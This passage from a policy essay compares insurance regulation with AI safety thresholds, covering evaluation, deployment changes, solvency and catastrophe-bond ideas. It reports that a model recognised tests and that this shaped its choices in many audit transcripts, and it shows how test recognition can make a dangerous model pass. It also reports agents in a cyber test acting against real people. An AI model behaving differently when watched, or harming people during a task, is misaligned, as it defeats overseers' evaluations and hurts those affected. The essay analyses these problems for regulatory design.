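Extra trials also help less if a system behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use. The LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's internal investigations found Claude Mythos 5.2 more aware of being tested than the company's other recent models. It also reports that Anthropic acknowledges this affects how confident it can be in the model's safety.

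Anthropic looked inside the model for signs of awareness that it was being tested. It found that this awareness had influenced a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts from its automated audits, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, a regulator cannot correct the test results for this effect.

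The error in measured rates could be large. Suppose two models each act dangerously in 2% of real situations and unrecognised tests, but in only 0.5% of the tests they recognise. If the first recognises 40% of its tests, its measured rate is 1.4%. If the second recognises 90%, its measured rate is 0.65%. A limit of 1% would block the first model and allow the second, even though they are equally dangerous in use.

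Test results may not predict how a system performs in use, but insurers mostly avoid this problem because they learn from real claims. A driver may take more care while a tracking device is in the car, but the insurer can still compare the readings with later crashes. Sepsis software that does well on one hospital's old records may do worse on another hospital's patients, even though it cannot detect that it is being tested. In both cases, somebody has to keep measuring results in actual use. Deployers are best placed to collect that evidence, but a regulator may have to require it. A limit that relies only on tests before release is weak whether a regulator or a firm sets it.

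### When the risk changes but the model does not

An insurer's filed rating plan gives the same price for the same information until the insurer changes the plan, but an AI system can become more dangerous even if nobody changes the underlying model.

Edin Imsirovic of AM Best told state insurance regulators in August 2026 that approving a model may not be the same as approving its deployment, according to minutes published by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Imsirovic cited simulated cyberattacks run by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. When the institute raised the computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by 59% without any retraining.

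A system's tools and permissions matter too. An insurer could use the same model in one system that summarises claims and another that pays them, but only the second could send money to the wrong person. The AISI reviewed more than 177,000 tools for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Tools that change something in an outside system grew from about a quarter to 65% of usage in 16 months.

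The deployer decides what an AI system may do, which favours setting thresholds for each deployment. A regulator could still specify which changes require a new test. Imsirovic called these changes "revalidation triggers". They might include giving the system permission to make payments or increasing its computing budget tenfold.

Imsirovic also warned that many insurers may depend on the same vendor, so one weakness could affect all of them at once. This weakens the argument that local thresholds keep mistakes from spreading, because hospitals that buy the same faulty model may all get poor results whatever cut-offs they choose. A regulator that collects data from all the hospitals can see this shared risk, which is hidden from a hospital that sees only its own dependence on the vendor.

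### Licences, filings and actuaries

American insurers need a state licence and usually have to file their prices, and the actuaries they rely on must follow professional standards. A commissioner can leave a lot to an insurer's judgment partly because an actuary who signs a careless justification risks professional discipline.

AI regulators have only some of these tools. The technical documentation required by the EU's AI Act will resemble a rate filing once the duties for high-risk systems apply. But most AI developers do not need a licence, although the campaign group ControlAI wants governments to require one for frontier developers. AI engineers also have no binding professional standards like those for actuaries. Li, Molisho and Jones, members of a Canadian actuarial committee, argue that existing actuarial standards can apply directly to AI. That may work well inside insurance companies,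 but few hospitals or police forces employ actuaries who could apply the standards.

The bodies that test frontier AI are also still learning to do so safely. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By October it could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

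Insurance regulators have also had to learn about new technology. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Applying Cyber Lessons to Regulating AI*, the NAIC found when drafting a model law on data security that expertise varied among regulators as well as insurers. A regulator with little expertise may prefer a common threshold because enforcing one is easier than reviewing each firm's evidence, but that regulator is also more likely to set the threshold badly.

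Individual review is more practical when there are few firms. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimates that only five to ten American companies produce frontier AI, so a small expert team could examine each closely, though it would have fewer companies to compare than an insurance commissioner usually has. The same team could not review every hospital's sepsis alerts.

### Sharing costs and preventing harm

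The most important difference is that the test for a rating factor concerns how customers share a cost, while a safety threshold concerns how much harm occurs. In the earlier car insurance example, a price ratio of 2.0 made class B pay too much and class A too little, but the insurer still collected $8.2 million. Changing the price did not by itself cause or prevent any crashes, whereas changing the cut-off for sepsis alerts can affect how many patients die.

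Accurate prediction is therefore a much better defence for an insurer than for a company that deploys AI. An insurer can set fair prices if it correctly predicts how many crashes its customers will have. But if a carmaker's software causes 1,000 crashes, the carmaker still has to explain why anyone should accept them, even if it predicted the number correctly.

The distinction is not absolute. Fröhlich and Williamson describe car insurers that track driving and adjust premiums to try to prevent losses. Some AI systems also mainly decide who gets something, such as a loan or a job. A regulator could reasonably follow the rating-factor model for these systems and ask each firm to justify the characteristics it uses. That model offers much less guidance on how many injuries a self-driving car should be allowed to cause, where the case for a limit set from outside the firm is stronger.

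### Is solvency the closer parallel?

Solvency rules resemble safety thresholds more closely. They are meant to reduce the chance that an insurer fails and leaves its customers with unpaid claims. Most customers cannot judge that risk, just as most patients cannot judge a hospital's software.

| | Rating factors | Solvency | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Who should pay how much? | How likely is the insurer to fail? | How likely is serious harm? |
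| Main evidence | Claims for each class of customer | Accounts and expected claims | Tests, incidents and results in use |
| Common numbers | No minimum accuracy | Capital ratios that trigger intervention | Few so far |

If solvency regulation is the better guide, AI regulators should set a common measure and several levels of intervention, as insurance regulators do for capital. Firms whose systems could do more harm would need stronger safeguards, even though the trigger levels would be the same for all firms. This supports dividing the decision, with the limit for the worst cases set centrally.

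Insurance capital formulas rely on audited accounts and a long record of insurers that failed, but AI regulators have no comparable record of catastrophes. Capital also pays for losses without necessarily preventing them, and no payment can reverse a death. A developer with $100 billion in the bank can compensate more people than one with $10 billion, but the extra money does not make its models safer.

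When past data are a poor guide, solvency regulators can ask about scenarios instead. California has proposed that insurers model how climate change, cybersecurity and AI might affect their capital needs, according to Insurance Insider US's *California proposes regs requiring insurers to report climate, AI risk scenarios*. An AI regulator could similarly ask hospitals what would happen if a vendor's update doubled the number of missed sepsis cases for a week. The answers could show which hospitals had no way to notice the problem, though they would not provide an error rate.

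In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) borrows a different part of the solvency system. When an American insurer fails, a state guaranty association uses money from other insurers to pay the failed insurer's customers' claims. Friedman would similarly make frontier AI companies cover catastrophic damages that one of them cannot pay. Suppose a company causes $500 billion of damage and can pay only $100 billion. A rival judged to account for a quarter of the other companies' combined risk would owe a quarter of the remaining $400 billion, or $100 billion. Each company would then have a financial reason to watch its rivals, which might reduce the pressure to cut corners.

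Companies might also take less care if others will pay for their mistakes, a problem known as moral hazard. Friedman's main answer is to make the responsible company use up its own funds first. The small number of companies is a harder problem, since a large enough catastrophe could bankrupt all of them. The formula for each company's share might depend partly on computing power and model size, so it could understate the risk from an efficient but dangerous model, as California's compute threshold can.

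### Insurers as private regulators

Insurers might also regulate AI themselves, by charging riskier companies more or refusing to cover those without certain safeguards. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when this reduces harm rather than just spreading its cost. Critics such as the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt that it usually reduces harm. According to Trout's summary of the objections, insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, failed to coordinate, and encouraged policyholders to comply superficially or hide information.

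Trout thinks insurance could still reduce catastrophic risks from frontier AI, but probably not without government intervention. Trout proposes mandatory catastrophe insurance, designed to encourage a single specialist insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so this favourable view of insurance deserves some caution. But even this proposal relies on a government to decide who must buy cover and for which harms.

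Investors would need a common measure as well. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds that would cost developers more if they scored badly on a standardised, independent safety index. This would give developers a reason to improve without a fixed limit on risk. But if the index relied on tests that models could recognise, the most dangerous models could score well. Investors would then undercharge their developers, just as a regulator relying on those tests would approve the models.
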